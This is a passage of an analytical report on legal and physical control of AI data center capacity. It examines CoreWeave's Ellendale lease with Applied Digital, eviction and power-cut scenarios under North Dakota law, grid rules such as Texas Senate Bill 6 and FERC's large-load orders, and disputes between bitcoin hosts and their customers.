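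The public text of the lease lets the landlord end it in one situation where CoreWeave has done nothing wrong. Under clause 9.1, the landlord may terminate if a fire or other disaster damages any part of the building and it reasonably estimates that repairs will take more than 180 days. CoreWeave would have at least 60 days to move out. The right applies to the whole lease, so CoreWeave could lose all six halls if one needed seven months of repairs. During a shortage of data center space, the landlord might prefer to rebuild for a tenant that would pay more.

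CoreWeave can also terminate after a disaster if repairs take more than 180 days and the damage either cuts its available power below 90 percent of the contracted amount or prevents it from using the space much as before. It has no published right to require rebuilding. Bishop and Kuschel recommend that data center tenants consider negotiating for that right, even if they have to pay some of the cost, because a powered site is so hard to replace.

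Clause 9.1 also covers eminent domain, a government's power to take property for public use. If a government takes all or nearly all of the building, the lease ends when title passes. The landlord collects the compensation for the property, and CoreWeave can claim separately for its improvements and moving costs. The lease defines the property as the land, the building and the landlord's own equipment, so a government that took only the property would get a powered building without CoreWeave's chips.

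### Who may use the halls

The landlord has almost no say in what the chips are used for. Clause 6.1 lets CoreWeave use the halls for computers, network equipment and general data center purposes. CoreWeave must obey the law, avoid damaging the building and stay within a floor load of 500 pounds per square foot. It does not need the landlord's approval to train a particular model or serve a particular AI developer.

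The landlord can change the building's rules, but not in a way that raises CoreWeave's costs under the lease or interferes with its permitted use. Breaking a rule counts as a default only if it is one of the seven labeled "Critical to Operations", which are in one of the missing schedules.

CoreWeave usually needs the landlord's consent to assign the lease or sublet the space, and the landlord cannot unreasonably refuse. Some transfers need no consent, but the public copy of the lease omits their definition. In March 2026, a CoreWeave subsidiary took over the lease obligations for some halls in Ellendale's other two buildings, according to The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Modifies Ellendale Data Center Leases Following CoreWeave Credit Upgrade* (2026).

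Hosting customers is easier, because clause 10.5 lets CoreWeave allow customers to install their own computers in its halls without asking the landlord. Customers that rent CoreWeave's chips over a network do not appear to need the landlord's approval either. The lease restricts agreements for the "use, occupancy or utilization" of the space. For tax reasons, it bars any such agreement in which 15 percent or more of CoreWeave's fees come from movable property. Chip rental would break this rule if it counted as use of the space, because most of the fee pays for machines. CoreWeave and its landlord presumably did not intend to ban CoreWeave's main business, so chip rental probably does not count as use of the space.

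CoreWeave can therefore redirect its chips from one AI developer to another without involving the landlord. The developers have less protection than CoreWeave. Under clause 17.15, the landlord owes its obligations only to CoreWeave, and the rights of a customer with its own machines in the halls rank below the lease. If the lease ended, that customer would also have to move out and would have no claim against the landlord under the lease.

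Under clause 17.17, the landlord keeps all rights over the property that the lease does not give away, provided that it does not impair CoreWeave's access or use. These are residual rights in Grossman and Hart's sense. The landlord can create other tenancies on the property, but CoreWeave has already rented all six halls, so the landlord has little scope to redirect computing capacity to other companies.

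### Limits on selling to a competitor

Clause 16.4 is meant to stop a competitor of CoreWeave from gaining influence over the halls by buying the building. Until the last hall is ready, the landlord can sell the property only to an affiliate, although it can pledge its interest to lenders. After that, it can sell without CoreWeave's approval if the buyer meets a list of conditions. Any other sale needs CoreWeave's approval, which CoreWeave cannot unreasonably refuse.

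To meet the conditions, a buyer must not be a competitor of CoreWeave or in a major lawsuit with it. Competitors are the companies CoreWeave lists as such in its securities filings, plus a limited number of others it can name by written notice. The buyer must have at least as much in net assets as the landlord had when it signed the lease. It must also have experience with similar data centers, including liquid cooling, or have an operator with that experience.

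One exception allows a sale to go ahead within a set period if the landlord signs a preliminary agreement with a company that is not on CoreWeave's list of rivals and the deal becomes public before CoreWeave adds the company. CoreWeave therefore has to name likely rivals before they start to buy.

If someone bought Applied Digital itself, the direct votes in its landlord subsidiary would not change hands, and the lease's general limit on changes of ownership mentions only those votes. A separate sentence bars the landlord from letting a competitor acquire control of it, and the lease defines control to include indirect control. A competitor that bought Applied Digital would probably put the subsidiary in breach, while another buyer might not need CoreWeave's approval. Parts of the clause are missing, so neither conclusion is certain.

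Such restrictions are common in data center leases because the tenant depends on the landlord's services, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *Data Centers* (2026). Bishop and Kuschel say they are uncommon in other leases and where the tenant has little leverage. The detail in clause 16.4 suggests that CoreWeave had a lot of leverage. But the clause limits who may own Building 4, and nothing in the public text prevents Applied Digital from leasing another building on the campus to a CoreWeave competitor.

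CoreWeave also has a financial interest in the landlord's parent, Applied Digital. When CoreWeave signed the two earlier leases, it received warrants giving it the right to buy about 13 million Applied Digital shares at $7.19 each. Applied Digital promised more warrants whenever CoreWeave leased additional capacity. The warrants let CoreWeave profit if Applied Digital's share price rises, but they do not give it control of the landlord.

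### The landlord's claim on the chips

A landlord's lien is a claim on a tenant's belongings as security for unpaid rent. Kohli and colleagues' figures work out to $13–17 million per MW, so the chips and servers in 150 MW of halls would cost about $2.0–2.6 billion. A landlord that could seize them after a missed payment would have great leverage over the tenant.

In clause 14.5, the landlord gives up any contractual, statutory or constitutional lien on CoreWeave's property in the halls. The only exception is for judgment liens, which the landlord could obtain if it sued CoreWeave and won. Morgan Lewis advises companies to consider lien waivers in colocation agreements because AI chips are valuable and scarce.

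The landlord still has one way to end up with the chips. CoreWeave must remove its equipment after the lease ends. Anything it hasn't removed within 30 days of receiving written notice counts as abandoned under the lease, and the landlord can dispose of it as it likes. CoreWeave is unlikely to leave $2 billion of servers behind by choice. In a bankruptcy, however, it might be unable to move them in time, though its lenders might claim them before the landlord could.

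### What the public copy leaves out

Applied Digital did not publish any of the lease's schedules. The omission matters most for power cuts, because clause 7.2 refers to Schedule F for the landlord's essential services and CoreWeave's remedies if those services stop.

Similar agreements suggest what Schedule F might contain. BCLP's *Structuring the next generation of data centre tenant agreements* (2026) describes service agreements that cover uptime, voltage, temperature, humidity and how fast the landlord's engineers respond. BCLP considers 99.999 percent the minimum uptime for power and cooling, or about five minutes of downtime a year. A landlord that misses its targets usually owes the tenant rent credits, and Orrick adds that repeated failures may let the tenant terminate some or all of the lease. Applied Digital confirms that the leases for Buildings 2 and 3 include service credits.

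Building 4 may not have the same uptime guarantee. Analysys Mason found that data centers built for neoclouds often have less backup equipment, and the public copy omits the building's backup power specifications.

| Missing term | What is unknown without it |
|---|---|
| Schedule F, essential services | The promised uptime, the compensation for outages and whether the landlord may ever suspend service |
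| Clause 16.1.3, self-help | Whether CoreWeave's staff may restore the power or cooling themselves |
| Clause 6.4, electricity limit | What the landlord may do if CoreWeave draws more than 25 MW in a hall |
| Clause 17.16 and Schedule N, access and security | When the landlord's staff may enter the halls |
| Clause 16.5, landlord services | Whether another company can take over as facility operator |
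| Definition of force majeure | Which events outside the landlord's control excuse an outage |
| Time limits in clauses 15 and 16 | How long each side has to correct a breach |
| Liability caps and their exceptions | How much a deliberate power cut could cost the landlord |

Only the heading of the self-help clause, 16.1.3, is public, and the missing text is especially important. Bishop and Kuschel report that tenants want very clear self-help rights so they can deal quickly with anything that threatens their operations. The clause could give CoreWeave the right to restore its own power, attach conditions to that right or rule it out.

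CoreWeave may also take over the landlord's electricity contract if the utility agrees, but that would not give it control of the breakers inside the building.

### A missed rent payment

Suppose CoreWeave fails to pay about $22 million of rent due on Monday, June 1. The landlord can send a written notice the next day. CoreWeave then has a set number of business days to pay before it is in default. That number is missing, but if it were ten, CoreWeave would have until June 16. It could also owe a late charge and interest from June 15, although the lease forgives some late payments if CoreWeave pays soon after a notice.

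After a default, clause 15.2 allows the landlord every remedy available under the law, including termination and damages. The public text does not include a right to turn off the power. Morgan Lewis notes that a colocation provider, by contrast, may be able to suspend service because a customer's finances look weak. The lease's published list of defaults does not include a decline in CoreWeave's finances, which puts CoreWeave in a stronger position than such a customer.

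The landlord's safest way to remove CoreWeave is to sue for eviction, which can be quick. The North Dakota Century Code's *Eviction* chapter lets a landlord sue once the rent is three days late, after giving three days' written notice. CoreWeave and its landlord agreed that the notice periods in their lease replace those in the law, so the landlord might try to skip the three-day notice. But doing so would save only three days and risk losing the case on a technicality.

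If the landlord gave the statutory notice on June 17, it could file the case on Monday, June 22. If the court issued the summons that day, it would have to set CoreWeave's appearance for 3 to 15 days later, between June 25 and July 7. CoreWeave could not bring counterclaims, except to offset money that the landlord demanded. It would have to bring a claim about bad cooling, for example, in a separate lawsuit.

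If the landlord wins, the North Dakota Century Code entitles it to the premises immediately. The judge can give CoreWeave up to five more days if CoreWeave shows that leaving sooner would cause it substantial hardship. CoreWeave could therefore lose the building between 24 and 41 days after missing the payment. This assumes the judge rules at the first hearing, which might not happen in a dispute worth billions of dollars.

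CoreWeave can avoid all this by paying before it is in default. Paying late is riskier because clause 3.2 lets the landlord accept money after terminating the lease without having to reinstate it. Facilities Dive reports that only 1.4 percent of capacity in the main US data center markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, so a replacement tenant might well pay more, which could tempt a landlord to terminate. A judge might be reluctant to end such a large lease over one late payment, but the eviction chapter contains no exception for large leases.

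Even after an eviction, CoreWeave would need time to remove its chips. If it deliberately stayed on, the North Dakota Century Code's *Damages and Compensatory Relief* chapter would let the landlord claim double the property's yearly value for the time it stayed, plus compensation for the landlord's losses. Once the halls were empty, the landlord would lose about $22 million a month until a new tenant started paying.

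### A deliberate power cut

If CoreWeave had paid its rent and the landlord cut the power to make it accept a higher rent, the landlord would breach its promise of quiet enjoyment and almost certainly its promise about utilities. At Ellendale, the servers would stop within minutes once the backup power was off too. Some bitcoin hosts have shut off customers' machines in disputes.

The lease's own remedies would be slow. CoreWeave would have to give written notice and wait an unspecified number of days before the landlord was in default. It could then terminate the lease, but it would have to find space elsewhere for 150 MW of chips. According to Facilities Dive, less than 1,500 MW of future capacity was still available across all the main markets in mid-2026, about six months' worth of demand.

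CoreWeave would probably ask a North Dakota court for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that could require the landlord to turn the power back on. Clause 16.1.2 preserves CoreWeave's right to seek such orders after a landlord default, and CoreWeave could argue that an emergency cannot wait for the notice period to end. Judges can sometimes issue emergency orders within a day, but this is not guaranteed. Under the lease, senior executives from both sides should also try to settle disputes before either side sues, where practicable.

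A judge deciding whether to grant an emergency order usually considers whether money could make up for the harm later. Clause 14.3 bars both sides from claiming lost profits and other indirect losses, so CoreWeave could argue that damages would never cover most of the harm.

If the landlord also forced CoreWeave's staff out of the building, CoreWeave could use a faster procedure with fixed deadlines. The North Dakota Century Code lets someone who has lost possession through force or threats bring an eviction case to get it back. Such a case does not require three days' notice, and the appearance again takes place 3 to 15 days after the summons. A power cut alone fits this procedure less well, because CoreWeave would still possess the halls.

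Whether the landlord cuts the power or locks the doors also affects the damages. Under the North Dakota Century Code, someone who forcibly excludes another from real property owes three times the harm caused. If the landlord cut the power, CoreWeave could argue that the landlord had in effect excluded it, because a data hall is useless without power. The landlord could reply that CoreWeave's staff could still enter. The statute covers exclusion from possession and does not mention utilities, so the landlord has the better reading of the text unless it also locks the doors.

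For an ordinary breach of contract, CoreWeave could recover much less than it lost. If its hardware cost $2.0–2.6 billion and lasts seven years, each idle day wastes about $0.8–1.0 million of the hardware's value, not counting lost profit. The landlord would risk about $730,000 a day in rent, but how much it would lose depends on Schedule F. The ban on claims for lost profits and the cap on the landlord's liability could further reduce what the power cut costs it.

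These limits might not protect a landlord that acted on purpose. Under the North Dakota Century Code's *Unlawful and Voidable Contracts* chapter, a contract that exempts anyone from responsibility for willful injury to another person's property is against public policy. If the sudden loss of cooling damaged the servers, CoreWeave would have a strong argument that the landlord had to pay for them in full. It is less clear whether idle but undamaged servers count as injured property. The cap also has exceptions that the public copy omits, one of which may cover deliberate acts. Applied Digital has guaranteed its subsidiary's obligations, so CoreWeave would not have to rely on the subsidiary alone to pay.

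## Who holds the electricity supply at a converted mining site

A lease covers the use of a building, but a utility supplies the electricity under separate agreements, and the landlord can pass on only the power it gets under them. At a converted mining site, these agreements usually predate the AI tenant. The miner negotiated them for machines that could stop at any time, so the AI company may inherit terms that suit it badly.

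### The parts of a power supply

A grid connection agreement is a contract with the utility that owns the local power lines. It sets how many megawatts the site may draw, when they become available and who pays for new equipment. The landlord or one of its subsidiaries normally signs it, because few tenants will commit to a site that has no power. The agreement covers only one location, so a miner with 300 MW in West Texas cannot use that capacity in Ohio. A buyer of the site can usually take over the agreement if the utility consents.

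The official power customer may be a company with few assets. In March 2026, the data center developer Crusoe transferred a planned 260 MW AI data center in Armstrong County, Texas, to a company called Ensign Infrastructure, which replaced Crusoe as the power customer before state regulators. The law firm White & Case's alert *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes the transfer as a way to keep the project's liabilities off Crusoe's balance sheet.

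A supply contract covers the energy itself. In much of Texas, large customers buy energy from competing retailers, while a regulated utility owns the wires. In states without retail competition, such as North Dakota, one utility sells the energy and owns the wires, and a single agreement may cover both the connection and the energy. The landlord often holds the supply contract and bills the tenant, although a tenant in a powered shell may buy its own power. Transferring the contract generally requires the supplier's consent, and a supplier that agreed to a low price years ago has little reason to offer it to a new customer.

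The substation may belong to the utility or its customer. If the landlord owns it, it normally passes to whoever buys the site. Whoever operates the substation can switch off every building it supplies, even if those buildings have different tenants.

The backup plant consists of batteries, generators and fuel, and it usually belongs to whoever fitted out the building.

| Part of the supply | Usual holder | Transfer | What the holder can do |
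|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection agreement | Landlord or its subsidiary | With the utility's consent, at the same site | Choose which building gets the megawatts, unless a lease commits them |
| Supply contract | Landlord, sometimes the tenant | With the supplier's consent | Resell unused energy, if the contract allows it |
| Substation | Utility or landlord | With the site, if the landlord owns it | Switch off everything behind it |
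| Backup plant | Landlord in turnkey space, tenant in a shell | With the building, or by moving the equipment | Keep the computers running through a grid outage, or let them stop |

Miners know that the grid connection is their most valuable asset. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Core Scientific said it planned to convert its remaining mines in order to "retain access to electrical power under our control". It also announced an agreement to expand into Hunt County, Texas, where it expected about 430 MW of gross capacity. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid in most of the state, had already approved a schedule for increasing the site's power draw.

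### What miners gave for their connections

Electricity is a miner's largest running cost. In that quarter, Core Scientific spent $28.1 million on power to mine $42.2 million of bitcoin for itself, or about $1.50 of bitcoin per dollar of electricity. At that ratio, a miner paying $40 per megawatt-hour (MWh) would mine about $60 of bitcoin with each MWh. It would make more money by stopping and selling the power whenever the price exceeded $60. Few other electricity customers of this size would switch off at such a low price.

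This flexibility made miners easier to connect, because a utility that cannot serve another 300 MW on the hottest afternoons of the year may have plenty of power at other times. Under interruptible service, the customer accepts cuts when power is short, in return for a lower price or an earlier connection. In demand response, a grid operator or utility pays customers to reduce their use, or to stand ready to do so. A miner that has bought power in advance at a fixed price may also be able to stop its machines and sell the power back at the market price.

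Riot Platforms profited from both demand response and resale at its mine in Rockdale, Texas, during a heat wave in August 2023. Its production update for that month listed $24.2 million in credits for power it sold back and $7.4 million from demand response. Riot also mined 333 bitcoin, worth about $9 million at the time, so it earned more than three times as much by not using electricity as by mining. August was exceptional, though, and accounted for over 40 percent of Riot's roughly $71 million in power credits for the year.

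Anthropic now leases part of the Rockdale campus, and an AI developer has far less reason than a miner to stop computing on a hot afternoon.

### When an AI tenant takes over the load

The agreement with the utility stays the same when AI chips replace mining machines. If the site has interruptible service, the tenant faces the same power cuts unless the landlord can obtain firm service, which the utility may interrupt only in emergencies or when equipment fails.

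The tenant loses much more than a miner each time power is cut. By Pilz and Heim's figures, 1 MW of critical load runs about 780 H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour each, they would bring in about $1,570 an hour, or 26 times the miner's $60. Wholesale power prices in Texas can reach a cap of $5,000 per MWh, so a tenant could in theory gain by stopping for a few hours a year, but it would have to interrupt service to its own customers.

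A landlord also earns almost nothing from reselling electricity if the tenant pays for it. In the last quarter of 2025, Core Scientific charged its colocation customers $6.3 million for electricity that cost it $6.2 million. A landlord might want to shut down the halls and sell the power during a price spike, but that would breach a typical AI lease.

The damage from a power cut depends partly on how much warning the cloud operator gets. With 30 minutes' notice, it can save a copy of a training run and shut down its servers safely, so it loses little besides computing time during the outage. With no notice and no batteries, it also loses unsaved work, and some hardware may fail.

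Batteries and generators can turn an interruptible connection into a nearly continuous supply if they can run for as long as each interruption lasts. Keeping 100 MW running takes about 8 MWh of batteries for five minutes and 400 MWh for four hours. Generators can run for longer, although air-quality permits often limit the hours diesel generators may operate. Many neocloud sites have little backup generation, so their chips would stop during an interruption.

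A landlord can also keep some of its mining machines as a buffer. If the utility asks a 300 MW site to give up 60 MW, the landlord can switch off 60 MW of mining and keep the AI halls running. This works only if the utility asks for part of the load.

Backup equipment makes a tenant less dependent on the grid but can make it more dependent on its landlord. In turnkey colocation, the landlord's staff run the generators, so they decide whether the halls keep power during a grid outage.

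### Who can order a cut

A grid operator balances supply and demand across a region. When power runs short, it first calls on customers that have agreed to reduce their use. As a last resort, it orders utilities to cut a stated number of megawatts, and the utilities choose the circuits and open the switches. A utility can also disconnect a single customer for reasons such as an unpaid bill or a safety hazard. State legislatures and regulators mostly act in advance by setting the conditions under which the operator or the utility may cut off a customer.

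A grid operator issues a general shortage order because of the state of the grid, and the order ends when the shortage does. The operator doesn't need to know which AI developer is using a building. The order stops computing for everyone at the affected site who lacks backup power. It redirects electricity to other consumers, but it doesn't let anyone else use the chips.

Cutting off power to one user requires a reason specific to that user, and the cut can last until the user pays, complies or leaves. If the landlord is the utility's customer and doesn't pay its electricity bill, the utility may disconnect the building even though the tenant has paid the landlord in full.

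The same switch can be used for both kinds of cut, so a tenant relies on utility law and contracts for protection against a targeted cut. The tenant may have to enforce them after the power has gone off.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas set rules for large electricity customers in Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on June 20, 2025. Its main requirements apply to customers that want at least 75 MW. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 Reforms Interconnection and Co-Location Rules for Data Centers*, the law makes large customers contribute to the cost of their connections. It also requires the Public Utility Commission of Texas to create mandatory and voluntary programs for reducing these customers' demand.

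The mandatory cuts apply to large customers that connect from January 1, 2026, according to the Compute Law Blog. Utilities must be able to curtail these customers when ERCOT orders outages. A mine that connected earlier appears to be exempt, which makes its connection more attractive to an AI tenant. It is less clear what happens if the landlord later enlarges the connection. An older site can still lose power in an ordinary grid emergency.

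The commission applies stricter conditions to new data centers and other large loads that share a grid connection with an existing power plant. Such a data center must be able to stop drawing power within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction from ERCOT. It receives no compensation and may not take part in paid demand-response programs, whereas miners with a similar duty earn income from stopping.

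On July 24, 2026, the commission ruled for the first time on how far this duty extends, in a case about Crusoe's former project in Armstrong County. The data center, which Google was helping to develop, was to share a connection with a 265.5 MW wind farm. A neighboring Crusoe data center already used the same connection and had to be able to shed 265.5 MW. ERCOT wanted the new 260 MW facility to be able to shut down too, bringing the total to 525.5 MW, almost twice the wind farm's capacity.

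According to White & Case, the companies called this double-counting and argued that the law was meant only to make up for the generation the arrangement took from the grid. The commission replied that if only one data center stopped, the other would use the wind power, and none of it would reach the public. It also rejected Crusoe's warning that 30-minute shutdowns could damage servers and destroy data, treating this as a commercial risk the developer had accepted in return for a faster connection.

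The companies won a promise of at least 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". They must apply for a review of the conditions three to five years after the order. The conditions, including the duty to stop, also bind later owners until the commission changes them.

These are still general shortage rules, because they apply only in a grid emergency and do not depend on who the AI developer is. But they single out a type of customer, so in practice one campus can lose power while its neighbors keep theirs. The wider Armstrong County site also had 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines under construction. ERCOT could not cut power to chips running on those turbines, but whoever runs the turbines could.

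ERCOT offers large customers other ways to connect. Under a process approved in June 2026, a customer can connect if it lets ERCOT reduce its draw when local lines are overloaded, the American Public Power Association reports. Another option caps how much a site with its own generation may take from the grid. In July, the commission also approved "ride-through" rules for voltage and frequency disturbances (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves 'ride-through' rules for data centers*). Such rules address the risk that many data centers will drop off the grid at once during a brief disturbance and make it worse.

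On September 18, 2026, the commission adopted its general standards for connecting large customers, which it had softened since March (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). According to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026), the commission dropped a proposed nonrefundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, which would have cost a 300 MW project $15 million, and set a flat $100,000 charge to begin a study. The same source reports that a customer can fall up to 24 months behind its schedule for drawing power before the utility has to report the unused capacity to ERCOT. A landlord can therefore hold a large connection fairly cheaply while it looks for a tenant or waits for rents to rise.

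New connections were on hold at the time. In August, Abbott had ordered an audit of every data center in ERCOT's queue, which stood at 474,000 MW. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reported that projects could be refused access to the grid if they failed to disclose their owners and finances. White & Case read Abbott's letter more narrowly, as a request for information that changed no policy. On either reading, the audit concerned projects waiting to connect and gave the state no new way to disconnect a running site, though it made existing connections scarcer by comparison.

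### Federal rules for large loads

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission but has little authority over ERCOT. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for large customers. The operators had to address, among other subjects, new transmission services for customers that can reduce their demand. The orders did not themselves change any operator's rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. They also did not cover regions without such an operator, although White & Case note that FERC kept a separate rulemaking open for those regions.

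One of the six, Southwest Power Pool, already had a service of this kind. FERC approved it in June 2026, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). Large customers can connect early and take non-firm service, which the operator can interrupt, for up to seven years. Kohli and colleagues estimate that AI chips last about that long on average, so a tenant might run its first generation of hardware entirely on interruptible power.

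PJM, whose region includes Northern Virginia, tried to go further by proposing to curtail large customers that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, 2026, because the curtailment intruded on the states' authority and appeared to discriminate (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The decision shows that a grid operator cannot simply choose a class of customers to cut first, even to prevent a shortage.

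It also showed that the boundary between federal and state authority is unsettled. In its June orders, FERC claimed exclusive jurisdiction over the terms of interstate transmission service for large loads, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). States still regulate much of the service that utilities provide to their own customers. A data center that objects to a curtailment rule may first have to establish which regulator had the power to make it.

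Grid operators filed new proposals for connecting large customers on November 16, and five operators had plans before FERC (Patel 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed studying large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while other operators concentrated on flexible demand and customers that bring their own generation (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). These were still proposals in early December, so a landlord outside Texas could not yet tell a tenant exactly what terms a new connection would carry.

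### Taking over the landlord's utility contract

The tenant can avoid some of these uncertainties by dealing with the utility itself. Clause 6.6 of the Ellendale lease, which Applied Digital published, lets CoreWeave take over the landlord's electricity agreement or sign its own agreement for the building. CoreWeave needs no reason, but it must give written notice and the utility must agree. The landlord has to cooperate, may not interfere with the new arrangement and keeps no rights under an agreement that CoreWeave takes over.

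The clause is most useful if the landlord is in financial trouble. Under clause 3.4, CoreWeave pays the landlord for the building's electricity within 30 days of being invoiced. If the landlord kept the money instead of paying the utility, CoreWeave could lose power even though it had paid. A direct contract would remove that risk. It would also stop the landlord from giving up the contract or trying to move the building's megawatts elsewhere on the campus. CoreWeave, not the landlord, would decide whether to join any demand-response program the utility offered.

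The landlord would lose much less of its physical control, because it would still maintain the electrical and cooling equipment inside the building. Its staff could stop CoreWeave's servers even if CoreWeave had a valid electricity contract and the utility delivered all the power it had promised.

Taking over the contract might weaken the landlord's promise to CoreWeave, in clause 1.2.1.2.2, not to reduce the utilities it has to provide. The landlord could argue that the promise no longer applied because it no longer had to provide electricity. CoreWeave could point to the ban on interference in clause 6.6 and to its right of quiet enjoyment, and it would probably win. But it would be wise to have the landlord confirm in writing that the promise still holds.

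The utility's consent is a bigger obstacle. The utility might want a large deposit, or it might need to split an agreement that covers several buildings. CoreWeave would also take on any minimum payments and curtailment duties in the agreement. Sorting this out could take months, so the clause offers little help once a landlord has cut the power. CoreWeave would need to use it while it and the landlord were still on good terms.

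If it did, CoreWeave could gain some leverage. Clause 6.6 does not require it to return the electricity contract when the lease ends, so a landlord that evicted CoreWeave could be left with a finished data center and no right to power it. The utility would probably rather serve a new tenant than leave the capacity unused, so CoreWeave could not expect to keep the building idle for long. But at the rent assumed for Building 4, each month of delay would cost the landlord about $22 million.

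## Cases in which hosts cut off their customers' machines

Since 2022, several bitcoin hosts have switched off, locked up or taken over their customers' machines. Two of them, Core Scientific and Riot, have since become landlords to AI companies. Records of these disputes show what a host may do when a contract becomes unfavorable to it, how soon a judge intervenes and who ends up paying. The customers owned mining machines or ordinary corporate servers rather than AI chips, so the cases apply to AI leases only by analogy.

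### Core Scientific and Celsius

In 2022, Core Scientific's largest customer was Celsius Mining, part of the crypto lender Celsius Network. Celsius had more than 37,000 machines in Core Scientific's buildings. A common mining machine of the time drew about 3.25 kilowatts, so Celsius's machines would have needed about 120 MW.

Core Scientific and Celsius disagreed about who had to pay when electricity prices rose. Their 2020 contract set a tariff but did not explicitly say that the tariff could change, according to Cryptonewz's *Core Scientific to Shut Down Celsius Crypto Mining Equipment* (2023). A Core Scientific executive testified that the contract implicitly allowed changes. Core Scientific reported in a September 2023 filing that Celsius paid the extra charges until it filed for bankruptcy in July 2022 and refused to pay them afterward. The earlier payments give the executive's reading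 some support. Celsius complained that Core Scientific had installed machines late and supplied less power than the contract required.

Core Scientific could not simply cut off Celsius's machines, because Celsius was in bankruptcy. A bankruptcy filing triggers an "automatic stay", which bars creditors from collecting old debts or seizing the company's property without the court's permission, and usually from ending its contracts. Celsius argued that even the higher electricity bills violated the stay, according to The Block's *Celsius Mining claims hosting provider Core Scientific violated bankruptcy terms*. In October, Core Scientific told the New York bankruptcy court handling Celsius's case that it planned to seek permission to end the contract. By the end of November, Celsius owed $7.8 million in power costs, according to The Block's *Core Scientific will cut power to 37,000 Celsius miners*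 (2023).

Core Scientific's position improved when it went bankrupt itself, in Texas, on December 21. Section 365 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company choose which of its unfinished contracts to keep ("assume") and which to abandon ("reject"). Rejection counts as a breach, so the other party can claim damages, but usually has to share whatever is left for unsecured creditors. The company needs the court's approval, which judges give unless the choice results from bad faith or whim, according to the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Interim Order on Phase 1 of Motion to Assume Executory Contracts* (2024).

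On December 28, Core Scientific asked to reject the Celsius contracts. It said it was losing $28,840 a day in power costs and could earn about $2 million a month by giving the space to other customers or filling it with its own machines. Celsius was willing to cancel the contracts and take its machines back, but wanted three more weeks and argued that the rejection would violate the stay. Judge David Jones disagreed about the stay. By the hearing on January 3, Celsius had agreed to let the machines be turned off that day if it could stop paying for them. The court's order gave Celsius 75 days to collect them at its own expense.

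Core Scientific kept Celsius's machines running for nearly six months after Celsius went bankrupt, then turned them off within two weeks of its own bankruptcy filing. Celsius consented, so the case is weak evidence that a host can shut down an unwilling customer. However, Celsius had little to gain by refusing, because the judge was ready to release Core Scientific.

Celsius later claimed $312 million, according to CoinDesk's *Celsius, Core Scientific Resolve Acrimonious Mining Dispute With $45M Deal* (2023). In September 2023 it settled by buying an unfinished mining site in Ward County, Texas, from Core Scientific for $45 million, paying $14 million in cash and covering the rest by dropping its claims under the hosting contracts. The settlement therefore valued those claims at $31 million, about a tenth of what Celsius had asked for. Celsius was also a major creditor of Core Scientific,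 with about $54 million of its secured notes, but this had not kept its machines running.

### What a tenant keeps if its landlord goes bankrupt

Section 365(h) of the Bankruptcy Code gives tenants of real estate a protection that a hosting customer may lack. If a bankrupt landlord rejects a lease, the tenant may be able to treat the lease as over and claim damages, or it can stay at the same rent for the rest of the term and any extensions the lease allows. A tenant that stays can deduct the value of whatever the landlord stops providing from its rent, but it cannot claim anything more for that loss.

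If Applied Digital's subsidiary went bankrupt and rejected the Ellendale lease, CoreWeave could therefore keep the halls, but it might lose the cooling, because a landlord that has rejected a lease no longer has to provide services. CoreWeave could withhold up to its whole rent, about $22 million a month on the assumption used earlier, and that would probably pay for another facility operator. But the new operator would need to use the landlord's pumps and switchgear, and it is unclear whether a right to stay in the halls includes a right to run them.

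The right to stay also applies only once the lease term has begun, so an AI company that has signed a lease for a hall still under construction may not have that right. Courts disagree about whether a bankrupt landlord can sell a building free of the tenant's right to stay.

A hosting customer must also show that its contract is a lease. Celsius had "master services agreements", and its machines were spread across Core Scientific's facilities, according to Blockworks' *Core Scientific To Switch Off Celsius’ Miners, Freeing Space for Other Clients*. Celsius would therefore have struggled to identify a specific space it had rented. A customer with exclusive use of a locked data hall has a much better argument, even if its contract is called a service agreement. The accounting test for a lease depends on similar facts, but a bankruptcy judge does not have to follow it.

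A bankrupt customer can use section 365 to keep a contract that the host wants to end, as long as it fixes its defaults, compensates the host for the losses they caused and shows that it can meet its future obligations. Rhodium, a bitcoin miner, used this power against its host in Texas.

### Whinstone and Rhodium

Rhodium's machines were at the Rockdale campus, hosted by Whinstone, which Riot bought in May 2021. In July 2020, Rhodium and Whinstone had signed one contract for 30 MW of power and twenty for 5 MW each, all at a fixed price. The 5 MW contracts had ten-year terms. A Rhodium affiliate added 25 MW in another building that November. Rhodium invested about $150 million at the site, where many of its machines sat in tanks of cooling fluid.

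Rhodium's restructuring officer testified in 2024 that its fixed contract price for power was "roughly $33" below the market price, presumably per MWh. On 125 MW of constant use, that comes to about $36 million a year. Whinstone therefore had a strong financial reason to want the contracts to end, though this may not have been its actual motive.

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Whinstone sent Rhodium three notices of default, alleging unpaid fees, leaks of cooling fluid and safety violations. In the last notice, it demanded $13.6 million, mostly for a revenue share that later agreements had given Whinstone in place of its 12.5 percent stake in a Rhodium company. Rhodium disputed the debt but paid $3 million toward other charges. Whinstone sued in May 2023, and in September the judge sent the case to arbitration. Whinstone asked the Texas Court of Appeals to intervene, but the court refused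 on November 22 (*In re Whinstone US, Inc*, 2023).

On the next business day, November 27, Whinstone sent a termination notice and turned off the power. It relied on a clause that let it suspend service if Rhodium did not pay within three business days of notice that a payment was overdue. The public text of CoreWeave's lease at Ellendale contains no such right.

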